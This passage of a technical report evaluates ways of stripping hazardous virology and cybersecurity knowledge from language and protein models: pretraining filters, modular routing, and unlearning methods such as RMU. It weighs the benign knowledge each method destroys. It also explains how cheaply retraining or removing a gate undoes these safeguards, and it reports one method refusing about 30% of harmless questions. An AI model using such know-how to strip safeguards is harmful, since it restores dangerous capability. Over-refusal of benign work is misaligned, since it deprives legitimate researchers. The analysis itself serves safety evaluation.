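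GRAM restored virology almost completely at 800 million parameters. REX's full models also came close to the original models overall after the same further training, scoring 0.2 to 1.5 points lower on MMLU and 2.3 to 6.0 points lower on hazardous questions. Jin and colleagues don't report the full models' scores on biology and health subjects. If those subjects accounted for the entire MMLU shortfall in the models targeted at biology, the models available to vetted users would still score 5 to 10 points lower on them than the originals.

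Users without access to a module lose all the benign knowledge in it. A medical student or a country vet is unlikely to apply for clearance to use a virology module, and might not get it. Benign text mislabeled as hazardous never needed restricting, but what the model learned from it is in the same module as the hazardous knowledge. To recover knowledge about dog distemper, the vet would have to qualify for access to knowledge about dangerous human viruses.

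Partial access to a module doesn't solve the loss of benign knowledge, because it restores the module's benign and hazardous contents together. Roland and colleagues showed that they could gradually restore a module's domain knowledge, without affecting general performance, by multiplying the module's output by a number between 0 and 1.

A developer could instead train one module on clearly hazardous text and another on doubtful text, and release the second module to everyone if experts later judged it harmless. On children's stories, GRAM still separated restricted topics from general ones with 20 modules, though somewhat less cleanly than with four. It might have more trouble with two modules on closely related parts of virology, because absorption could move hazardous knowledge into the doubtful module or benign knowledge into the hazardous one.

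Such a module would let a developer correct over-broad labels without retraining the whole model, and even an open-weight developer could publish one after releasing the model. This is still speculative. Roland and colleagues call their work preliminary, say that Anthropic has not applied it to production models, and have not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions.

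## Unlearning after training

A developer has to choose a filter or a routing method such as SGTM before pretraining begins, whereas unlearning starts from a finished model, possibly one that somebody else trained. Filtering requires labels only for the text to delete, because the model learns from everything else as usual. Unlearning alters a network that already contains both hazardous and benign knowledge, so the developer needs a forget corpus for damaging the hazardous knowledge and a retain corpus for protecting the rest.

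Two labelling errors can therefore harm benign knowledge. A benign paper may be in the forget corpus by mistake, or missing from the retain corpus. Filtering has no equivalent of the second error, since an unlabelled paper on cattle vaccines stays in the training data and the model learns from it. In unlearning, a paper in neither corpus has no effect on the training, so the model keeps its knowledge of the paper's subject only if the changes to the network happen not to affect that knowledge.

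### RMU's two-part objective

RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, is the method that later studies most often use for comparison. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with the WMDP questions. It works on activations, the lists of numbers that a layer of the network produces for each token. The researchers pick one layer and a random direction *u*, then train the model to minimise

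*L* = *L*_forget + α · *L*_retain

*L*_forget = average over forget tokens of ‖*h*(*t*) − *c* · *u*‖²

*L*_retain = average over retain tokens of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖²

Here *h*(*t*) is the layer's current activation for token *t*, *h*₀(*t*) is the activation for the same token in an untouched copy of the model, and *c* is a fixed number that sets how large the new activation should be.

The forget loss is lowest when every token in the forget corpus produces the same large, meaningless activation. Later layers process this activation poorly, so the model answers wrongly or writes gibberish. The retain loss is lowest when the model processes the retain corpus exactly as it did before. The weight α balances the two losses, much as the relative harm of missed hazards and wrongly removed benign text does when a developer chooses a filter's threshold.

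The formula doesn't measure how hazardous a token is. If the forget corpus contains a paper on making a virus more transmissible, RMU also disrupts the activations for the paper's sentences on growing cells and measuring antibodies. Lee and colleagues roughly scored the biology forget corpus for hazard, and about 60% of it fell below their threshold. The retain loss protects phrases that also occur in the retain corpus, such as "the results show", but it can't protect a laboratory technique that doesn't appear there.

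When the retain corpus is far from the target, unlearning removes benign knowledge even if every forget label is correct. Suppose the method changes a single linear layer as little as possible, so that one hazardous activation moves by a distance *d*. A benign activation of the same length moves by *d* times the cosine of the angle between the two. If the cosine is 0.6, the benign activation moves by 0.6*d*, even though the forget corpus contains no text like it. The retain loss can prevent this only if the retain corpus contains text with similar activations. Real networks are not linear, but knowledge that shares activations with the target is at risk in the same way.

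A retain corpus of benign virology could help preserve that knowledge. Li and colleagues collected retain corpora for biology and computer security, but RMU worked better with text that was clearly different from the forget corpus. Text that is too similar risks teaching the model the unlearned knowledge again. They therefore used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and acknowledged that it doesn't precisely specify what RMU should remove and what it should keep.

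### What the WMDP corpora leave out

Li and colleagues built both biology corpora from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The forget corpus includes the papers that experts used to write the WMDP biology questions. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the forget corpus has 24,453 papers and the retain corpus has 66,360. The retain figure may include some computer security text, because the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which helped create the benchmark, lists about 66,400 entries on its download page, *WMDP Benchmark*, for a set named simply "wmdp-corpora".

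The team built the retain corpus by sampling papers from across general biology, excluding the forget papers and any paper with keywords for the benchmark's topics. These topics include dual-use virology, viral vectors (viruses that carry genes into cells) and reverse genetics (reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence). The team did not publish the keywords.

Keyword filtering is meant to keep hazardous papers out of the retain corpus, where they would protect the knowledge that the method is supposed to damage. But a keyword for reverse genetics would exclude a study that uses the technique to make a flu vaccine along with one that uses it to make flu more dangerous. Unless the vaccine study was a source for WMDP questions, it ends up in neither the retain corpus nor the forget corpus. The retain corpus therefore protects subjects such as heart disease, which unlearning was unlikely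 to harm much, and offers little protection to vaccine research, disease surveillance and gene therapy.

Some of the breadth is deliberate. Viral vectors account for 345 of the 1,520 biology questions in the first version of WMDP. Li and colleagues say that research on these vectors has significant benefits for treatments such as gene therapy, but they judged that wide access to the details does little for the public and could do harm. A developer who disagrees would have to remove the vector papers from the forget corpus before using it.

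The benchmark's maintainers later corrected some labels by deleting biology questions with too little dual-use potential, according to their project notes, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms. The papers behind those questions may still be in the forget corpus, but outsiders can't easily check because Li and colleagues did not publish which paper each question came from.

The security corpora have a similar gap. The team searched the code-sharing site GitHub for terms such as "fuzzing", "dynamic analysis", "network sniffing" and "firewall bypass". A language model rated each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive content, and only passages rated 9 or 10 entered the forget corpus. CAIS lists about 1,000 of them. This filter excludes passages that merely mention hacking, but it does not identify techniques that defenders also need. Fuzzing, for example, means feeding a program unusual inputs until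 it fails, which developers do to find flaws before attackers do.

The search terms for the security retain corpus were data structures, databases, computer architecture, operating systems, web development and systems programming. None concerns defensive security, so a guide to patching a server was unlikely to be in either corpus.

### Losses near and far from the target

Li and colleagues reported scores for four MMLU subjects separately, two close to the targets and two further away. The scores below come from CUT, the first version of their method, which pushed activations along a direction derived from keywords. They applied it to biology and cybersecurity together in two open-weight models, Zephyr (7 billion parameters) and Yi (34 billion).

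| Test | Zephyr, before | Zephyr, after | Yi, before | Yi, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| Virology (near) | 52.4% | 22.9% | 56.6% | 27.7% |
| College biology (further) | 65.3% | 64.6% | 88.2% | 81.9% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| Computer security (near) | 63.0% | 50.0% | 84.0% | 46.0% |
| College computer science (further) | 50.0% | 47.0% | 67.0% | 52.0% |
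| All of MMLU | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

Both models fell close to chance in virology, while in college biology Zephyr kept 98% of its margin above chance and Yi kept 90%. Some of the virology loss is intended, because the subject overlaps with WMDP. But MMLU's virology questions also cover ordinary medicine, so the overlap can't easily explain a fall nearly to chance.

Yi kept only 36% of its margin above guessing in computer security and 64% in college computer science. Yi, the larger model, started 21 points ahead of Zephyr in computer security and finished 4 points behind, even though it retained slightly more of the hazardous security knowledge. This doesn't show that larger models lose more benign knowledge, because the team tuned the method separately for each model. It set α to 5,000 for Zephyr and 7 for Yi, and these values are hard to compare because activations differ in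 size between models.

The two computing subjects have only 100 questions each, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Zephyr's 13-point fall in computer security is just short of statistical significance in a comparison that doesn't match individual questions. Yi's 38-point fall in that subject is much too large to be sampling noise, and its 15-point fall in college computer science is just significant.

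RMU also removed benign knowledge. It lowered Zephyr's accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% on WMDP biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% on WMDP cybersecurity, while overall MMLU accuracy fell by only one point. Li and colleagues report that scores in college biology and college computer science were largely maintained, but scores in virology and computer security fell greatly. They describe the lost material as introductory and say that RMU unlearns too much.

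They expected unlearning to suit biology better than security, because some biological knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, is mainly useful for attack. In both models, however, virology lost a larger share of its margin than computer security did. Their reasoning may hold for the history, but the forget corpus covered much more. They did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure whether the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

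The team also tried removing knowledge of harmless school and university subjects, using textbooks as the forget corpora. When they used RMU to target international and professional law, accuracy in those subjects fell from 56.7% to 27.8%. Accuracy in jurisprudence, which the model was supposed to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%, a loss of about three quarters of its margin above guessing. When they targeted economics, accuracy in the related subject of econometrics fell only from 45.6% to 41.2%, which could be noise.

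A law textbook explains legal reasoning in general as well as the rules of one branch, so it is a very broad forget corpus for a narrow target. This breadth probably contributed to the loss in jurisprudence. But the team did not repeat the experiment with narrower passages from the same books, so it can't separate the effect of the corpus's breadth from the effect of the subjects' similarity.

### Damage that further training can undo

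Li and colleagues suspected that RMU hides knowledge more than erases it, since it changes only three layers. In an appendix on the earlier method, they trained an unlearned 7-billion-parameter model on cybersecurity text, and its score on the hazardous security questions recovered. They designed the method for models that stay on a company's servers, where users can't retrain the weights.

O'Brien and colleagues saw a similar weakness in circuit breaking, a related method that trains adapters to point the activations for forget text in a new direction while leaving those for retain text unchanged. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, even though that training did not target biology. Their filtered models did not regain hazardous knowledge after the same training.

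If unlearning only suppresses the benign knowledge, as it does the hazardous knowledge, a user of an open-weight model could probably recover the benign knowledge with little training, but the hazardous knowledge would likely return with it. Unlearning may therefore deprive ordinary users of knowledge about virology while barely delaying an attacker who can retrain the model.

Circuit breaking can also cause a loss that filtering does not. Filtered models could use a passage in the prompt that answered a hazardous question, but models with circuit breaking were worse at this. That is an advantage if the passage is dangerous, but if an over-broad forget corpus includes a benign speciality, pasting in the relevant paper may not help a researcher in that field.

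### Newer methods and what they protect

Li and colleagues reported separate scores for nearby subjects, but later work often reports only the average. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), which combines erasing knowledge with refusing to answer, describes MMLU as WMDP's retain set and accuracy on the two benchmarks as the measure of success. MMLU includes virology and computer security, but they have too few questions to affect its average much.

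Token Inoculation, a method by Lee and colleagues, has a better test. The model answers hazardous questions only after a special marker, which users never receive. On a 14-billion-parameter model, the method lowered accuracy on WMDP biology from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because the model refused most questions. RMU lowered accuracy to 22.9%.

The retain measure includes virology, and Lee and colleagues used it to choose the settings for every method. Their main score is the harmonic mean of two shares:

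safety = 1 − (WMDP accuracy after / WMDP accuracy before)

utility = virology accuracy after / virology accuracy before

Token Inoculation scored 0.83 and RMU 0.69. These scores imply that Token Inoculation kept about 90% of the original virology accuracy and RMU about 67%. RMU's loss is more serious than the 67% suggests, because a model that began at 50% accuracy would keep half of it by guessing. The methods differed by only 1.5 points on the wider average of biology, virology and non-science subjects, with Token Inoculation at 74.2% and RMU at 72.7%.

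Token Inoculation also had the highest score on the other four models, although its lead over ordinary refusal training on Phi-4 was small relative to the variation between runs. Its advantage was less clear when the models had to write their own answers. In one run of each method, the model trained with Token Inoculation answered 29.5% of the 166 virology questions correctly, only eight more questions than the model trained with RMU. It also refused 30.1% of these harmless questions.

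Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely when it retains hazardous knowledge. They tested this by varying the share of correct answers in the hazardous training examples from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge confined their refusals more closely to hazardous questions, with a correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs. If Lee and colleagues are right, removing this knowledge makes a model worse at distinguishing hazardous questions from related safe ones. But their method leaves the knowledge in the weights, so it is unsuitable for open-weight models. Labels still matter, because marking too many sentences as hazardous extends the refusals to benign subjects.

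*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) presents GUARD-IT, a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and intervenes only when a query resembles the forget corpus. GUARD-IT sorts the corpus into clusters by topic and records the model's average activation for each. A small separate model compares every query with the clusters. If the similarity to any cluster reaches a threshold (0.55 in the main experiments on Llama models), GUARD-IT turns the main model's activations away from that cluster's average, after subtracting the part that forget and retain text share. Other queries pass through unchanged.

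The gate confines the damage to queries that trigger it. When Turani and colleagues instead applied a single correction to every query, the smallest Llama model lost all measured usefulness. But most of their tests involve facts about invented authors, which are much easier to separate from other knowledge than attack techniques are from defensive ones. The gate's small model groups texts by topic rather than wording, so a question about repairing a security flaw may well trigger the gate, as well as one about exploiting it.

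The usefulness score in the tests on invented authors covers general knowledge and the authors the model wasn't meant to forget, so it doesn't measure knowledge of benign subjects close to a hazard. Turani and colleagues also tested GUARD-IT on WMDP and report that it makes the model forget without breaking it. But a model can stay usable overall and still lose benign knowledge of computer security. A separate score for that subject, and another for defensive tasks, would reveal such a loss.

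The method makes over-broad labels easier to correct. The developer stores the forgotten topics as a set of directions outside the model and can inspect or delete them. If one cluster contained mostly defensive security, deleting it would restore that knowledge without retraining. But an attacker who obtained the weights could remove the whole safeguard just as easily.

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) addresses the missing middle of the retain corpus by collecting benign questions that closely match hazardous ones. For example, it pairs a question about checking a patch with one about exploiting the same flaw. The method finds the directions that account for 95% of the variation in the model's activations on the benign questions, then changes the weights only along the remaining directions. In the linear example above, this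 would reduce the benign movement from 0.6*d* to nearly zero.

The retain measure, a set of matched benign questions, is also close to the target. One version of the method kept accuracy on these questions at 99.6% or higher but had only a small effect on hazardous knowledge. The WMDP cybersecurity score fell from 41.1% to 39.1% on Google's Gemma 3, a difference that could be noise, and from 38.4% to 31.5% on IBM's Granite. Scores near 100% also suggest that the benign questions were too easy to reveal a partial loss.

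The mathematical guarantee applies only to activations similar to those from the benign questions the developer collected. Knowledge of a defensive technique missing from that collection could still be left unprotected, as can knowledge from a vaccine study when keywords exclude the study from the WMDP retain corpus.

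## Protein and genome models filtered by type of virus

Some language models learn from biological sequences instead of prose. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 standard amino acids. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings by predicting hidden letters. A genome model trains similarly on the four letters of DNA. Biologists use both kinds of model to predict the effects of mutations and to design new molecules.

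Protein and genome models allow a cleaner test of label breadth than text models do. Public databases record which organism each protein came from, so developers can choose what to remove without a classifier or a threshold. They can remove the proteins of all viruses, or only those of viruses that infect people, and compare the results.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained 23 models using the architecture of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

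### Labels from virus taxonomy

The team used about 49.5 million proteins from UniRef50, a database that groups similar proteins and keeps one representative of each group. They defined four nested filters, each deleting everything the narrower ones delete.

| Filter | What it deletes | Proteins deleted | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses and relatives | All viral proteins, and other proteins that resemble them | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
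| All viruses | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Eukaryotic viruses | Virus families that infect animals, plants, fungi or other organisms whose cells have a nucleus | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Human viruses | Virus families that infect people | 55,929 | 0.11% |

Two narrower groups served only for testing: pathogens of concern (human viruses on export-control lists or US lists of regulated agents) and influenza A.

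Taxonomic labels contain some errors. The team took each virus's hosts from Virus-Host DB, a public database with gaps. *Evolution shapes and conserves genomic signatures in viruses* found hosts there for only 2,519 of 2,768 virus species. Maiwald and colleagues added three hantaviruses by hand because these viruses cause disease in people but had no human host on record.

Most of the over-labelling is deliberate. The host rule applies to whole virus families, so the human-virus filter also deletes canine distemper proteins, because distemper is in the same family as measles. The widest filter deletes about 1.9 million proteins from bacteria, animals and other organisms only because they resemble viral ones.

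Even a correct label records where a protein came from, not whether knowledge of it is dangerous. A surface protein that helps a virus enter cells may also be the main ingredient of a vaccine against it.

### Three tests of the filtered models

The team tested sequence prediction by hiding one amino acid at a time in proteins kept out of training. The loss, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct amino acid. If the loss rises by 0.1 nats, that probability has fallen by about 10% on average. A model that guessed evenly among the 20 amino acids would have a loss of 3.0 nats.

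The test of mutation effects uses laboratory experiments that measured how well many variants of a protein worked. A model can rank the same variants by the probability it assigns to each new letter relative to the original. The score is the rank correlation between the model's ranking and the measured one, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The team used 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins and 186 on other proteins.

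Contact prediction is the task of identifying amino acids that are far apart in a protein's chain but end up next to each other when it folds. The team fitted a simple statistical model to predict these contacts from the protein model's internal activity, then checked what share of its most confident predictions were right.

The all-virus filter did more damage to larger models, as text filters do. The table compares each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size.

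| Parameters | Increase in loss on viral proteins | Change in viral mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 nats | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 nats | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 nats | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 nats | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 nats | −0.124 |

The changes in the mutation score are statistically significant only for the two largest models. Contact precision on viral proteins fell by 1.6 percentage points in the model with 150 million parameters and by 2.8 points in the model with 3 billion.

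Non-viral proteins were almost unaffected. The loss on 3,000 of them stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered model's at every size, which is a change of less than 1% in the probability of the correct letter. The non-viral mutation score changed by less than 0.009. In the largest model, contact precision rose by 0.6 points on non-viral proteins, while the fall on viral proteins was more than four times as large. The gain may come from the extra training on the remaining proteins, but it may also be chance, because the team trained each model only once.

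An average over all non-viral proteins could still hide worse performance on those most similar to viral ones. The widest filter comes close to the controlled test of false positives that is missing for text filters, because it keeps the labels on viral proteins fixed and also deletes 1.9 million non-viral relatives. But these relatives make up only about 4% of non-viral proteins, so a typical sample of 3,000 would contain about 120 proteins like them. If the loss on those 120 rose by 0.15 nats, about as much as on viral proteins, the overall average would rise by only 0.006 nats.

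A larger set of about 246,000 non-viral proteins shows a faint sign of such a loss. On this set, the 650-million-parameter model trained without viruses did very slightly better than the unfiltered one, and the model that also lacked the relatives did very slightly worse. The gap between the two filtered models was 0.003 to 0.005 nats. If it came entirely from the 4%, the second model's loss on those proteins was about 0.1 nats higher. Maiwald and colleagues do not report results for the relatives separately, and a gap this small between single training runs could be chance.

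Deleting the relatives made the filter more effective. It raised the loss on viral proteins by a further 0.036 nats at 650 million parameters and 0.086 nats at 3 billion. The models had therefore been learning something about viruses from similar proteins in other organisms.

### Which viruses the models lost

The damage to viral proteins was very uneven. The next table breaks down the effect of the all-virus filter on the 650-million-parameter model.

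| Group | Test proteins | Increase in loss | Share of the total increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses of bacteria, and unclassified viruses | 1,462 | 0.029 nats | 6.5% |
| Other viruses of eukaryotes | 1,472 | 0.027 nats | 6.2% |
| Human viruses that are not pathogens of concern | 1,461 | 0.361 nats | 81.6% |
| Pathogens of concern, except influenza A | 493 | 0.070 nats | 5.3% |
| Influenza A | 273 | 0.008 nats | 0.3% |

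Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the total increase in the 3-billion-parameter model's loss under the all-virus filter, counting only families with at least 20 test proteins. That works out to roughly 0.7 nats for a retroviral protein, which halves the probability of the correct letter, and about 0.05 nats for other viral proteins.

The 77.5% partly reflects the composition of the test, where retroviruses made up 18% of the viral proteins, compared with only 3% in the training data. If the same average losses held across the whole database, retroviruses would account for about a third of the damage.

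The unfiltered 3-billion-parameter model was also best on retroviruses, with a loss of 1.05 nats, compared with 1.64 on the next-best family. Across families, the filter tended to do more damage where the unfiltered model was better, so filtering can appear harmless for a virus family because the model never learned much about it. The mutation score for influenza's family fell by only 0.018, but ESM-2 models are weak on viral proteins in general, and the damage from filtering was still growing when the team stopped training. Filtering might do much more damage to a stronger model's performance on influenza.

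Maiwald and colleagues put every viral protein in the forget set, so they count all of these losses as success. A developer worried about biological weapons might put only the pathogens of concern, including influenza A, in the forget set and move every other virus to the retain set. With that split, the 650-million-parameter model lost about 0.05 nats on the forget set and 0.14 nats on the benign viruses. The filter would have done nearly three times as much damage to knowledge the developer wanted to keep as to knowledge they wanted to remove, and the results for non-viral proteins would not show that damage.

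This regrouping has its own problems. HIV has killed tens of millions of people, and a control list may omit a dangerous virus because it would make a poor weapon. Loss also doesn't measure how much a model could help someone cause harm.

A narrower label might have avoided much of the damage. The human-virus filter deleted about one protein for every 42 that the widest filter deleted, yet it caused an increase of 0.102 nats on viral proteins, compared with 0.161 for the widest filter. At 650 million parameters, the two narrower filters mostly damaged only the families they deleted. If the label covers only human viruses, knowledge of bacterial and plant viruses largely survives.

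The team did not train a model after excluding only the pathogens of concern from the data, which would have been the most useful comparison for a developer choosing a label. That filter would probably have preserved what the model learned about retroviruses, since the damage mostly stayed within the deleted families. The same approach may work less well for text, because documents on different viruses have so much in common.

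### Vaccines, antivirals and gene therapy

Retroviruses matter to medicine beyond the treatment of HIV because gene therapists use modified ones as vectors. Another common vector, adeno-associated virus, causes no known disease but belongs to a family that infects people, so even the narrowest filter would delete its proteins.

In the tests, models trained without viral proteins ranked mutations in retroviral proteins much less accurately. In the largest model, the average correlation for retroviruses fell by 0.342 across six sets of measurements (95% confidence interval 0.203 to 0.481). Retroviruses were the only family with a clearly measurable drop. The correlation for the family that includes dengue and Zika fell by 0.294, but with only three sets of measurements, the confidence interval includes zero.

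A filtered model would plausibly also be worse at predicting which mutations let HIV resist a drug, or at suggesting changes to a vector's outer shell. Nobody tested the filtered models on either task, or on vaccine design. In the two largest models, filtering reduced accuracy more for a viral protein's fitness (how well it does its job) than for its stability. Vaccine designers often want a viral protein that keeps its shape, so they may lose less than researchers who study how viruses evolve. But the main benchmark has only six sets of stability measurements on viral proteins.

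Surveillance is a clearer example of benign work that uses viral knowledge. *Pathogen genomic surveillance and the AI revolution* describes two studies that combined ESM-2 with data on SARS-CoV-2. One used the model to predict which changes to the spike protein would help or harm the virus. The other trained ESM-2 further on coronavirus proteins and on how fast past variants had spread. A filter would probably harm the first kind of study more, because the further training in the second can replace some of what the filter removed.

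Other antiviral work may not need viral proteins in the training data. *Efficient evolution of human antibodies from general protein language models* reports using these models to improve human antibodies, including one that binds influenza. Antibodies like these are human proteins, so these filters would leave nearly all similar training data in place. However, nobody has repeated the work with a filtered model.

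Researchers also have alternatives to protein language models for some of the tasks that filtering harms, and these are often better. *A systematic evaluation of the language-of-viral-escape model using multiple machine learning frameworks* tested general protein models on HIV, influenza and SARS-CoV-2. The models were somewhat useful for predicting whether a mutated virus would still work, but methods based on a protein's structure generally did better. The models were weak at predicting whether the virus would escape the immune system.

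### The exclusions in ESM3-open and Evo 2

Developers of two well-known open-weight biology models have used filters of this kind. The supplement to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes et al., 2025) describes the filter for ESM3-open, a protein model with 1.4 billion parameters. The developers compiled about 4 million viral proteins, then added every known protein of the organisms on the US list of select agents and toxins, which includes bacteria such as the one that causes anthrax. They deleted the 10.6 million training sequences that closely matched proteins in either set.

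The second list is very broad. It contains 147,000 non-viral proteins, and most proteins in a dangerous bacterium do routine jobs such as digesting sugar or copying DNA. Harmless bacteria have similar proteins, so the matching step may have deleted some of those too.

Hayes and colleagues also removed 9,462 of the 68,103 keywords that users can put in a prompt to describe a protein's function, because those keywords were associated with viruses or toxins. They kept keywords that also applied to other proteins, such as "extracellular region", unless the keyword itself contained one of their filter terms.

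The team compared ESM3-open with a model trained with the same computing power on unfiltered data. Filtering lowered the mutation score from 0.28 to 0.17 on viral proteins but only from 0.46 to 0.45 on others. A score of 0.17 is no better than a standard table of how often one amino acid replaces another in nature. Accuracy in predicting the structures of viral proteins fell from 0.60 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, so structural knowledge survived much better. The team report only slight losses on general tests of structure. They give no separate score for the harmless relatives of listed bacteria, where the broad list would be most likely to cause loss of benign knowledge.

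Evo 2 is a genome model with versions of 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues write in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes to avoid spreading the ability to design dangerous human viruses. That label is broader than their aim because it also covers viruses of crops, insects and livestock. The team kept bacterial viruses, which doctors sometimes use to treat antibiotic-resistant infections.

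Evo 2 predicted the genomes of eukaryotic viruses poorly, and its scores did not correlate with the measured fitness of proteins from human viruses. The developers present both results as evidence that the exclusion worked. They did not train an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody knows how much of this weakness the filter caused. They also do not estimate how much the exclusion hinders researchers who work on vaccines or plant diseases.

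The model may also contain more knowledge of viruses than its poor scores suggest. Wei, Siegel and Henderson report in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that the internal activity of the smaller Evo 2 model still contained about as much information on the effects of viral mutations as an unfiltered ESM-2 model did. They add that the predictions, with a correlation of only about 0.2, were too inaccurate to be easily misused. That inaccuracy would also limit their use to a vaccine laboratory.

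### The price of restoring viral knowledge

A researcher who needs the missing knowledge can train a filtered model further on the deleted proteins, most of which are public. When Maiwald and colleagues did this, average performance on sequence prediction and mutation effects returned to the unfiltered model's level at every model size. Sequence prediction in the 3-billion-parameter model was the most expensive to restore, at about $47 to $79 of computing time. This estimate leaves out the work of finding and preparing the data and the wages of someone who knows how to train a model.

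The restored models still differed from the unfiltered ones. Each scored more than 0.05 below the unfiltered score on at most two of 45 sets of measurements on viral proteins. However, the largest shortfall was 0.136, which could matter to a laboratory studying that protein. Restoring viral knowledge in the 650-million-parameter model also raised its loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, more than the original filter had.

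The filtered 3-billion-parameter model regained some of its lost ability even without viral data. Training it on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins raised its viral mutation score from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which remained 0.091 ahead.

Because restoring the model costs little, over-broad labels do less lasting harm to a well-equipped laboratory, which can repair the model in a day. For the same reason, the filter offers little protection against anyone with similar skills. The cost rose with model size, so larger models may be harder for both legitimate users and attackers to restore. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the text filter of O'Brien and colleagues would also cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable documents.

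Skill is a larger obstacle than money for many benign users. A hospital virologist who has never trained a model can't easily restore the knowledge that filtering removed from one. AI coding agents are lowering this barrier for everyone, according to *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. GovAI concludes that developers of powerful biological models need safeguards beyond data filtering, and recommends programmes that verify users' identities and give trusted researchers access.

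For now, many researchers can avoid the problem by choosing a different model. The standard ESM-2 models are public, and their developers trained them without a virus filter. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* lists the Evo series among only a handful of biological design tools with any safeguard of this kind. As long as comparable unfiltered models are available, a filter on one model hinders benign users only slightly and gives the public little protection.

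Developers can use a much narrower label when they screen requests. *ESMC 6B*, Biohub's documentation for a newer protein model, says that Biohub's free online platform restricts keywords and sequences that correspond to controlled pathogens and toxins. A researcher working on a gene-therapy vector would be less likely to run into that restriction than into a filter on all viruses. But Biohub also published the model's weights, so users can avoid the screening.
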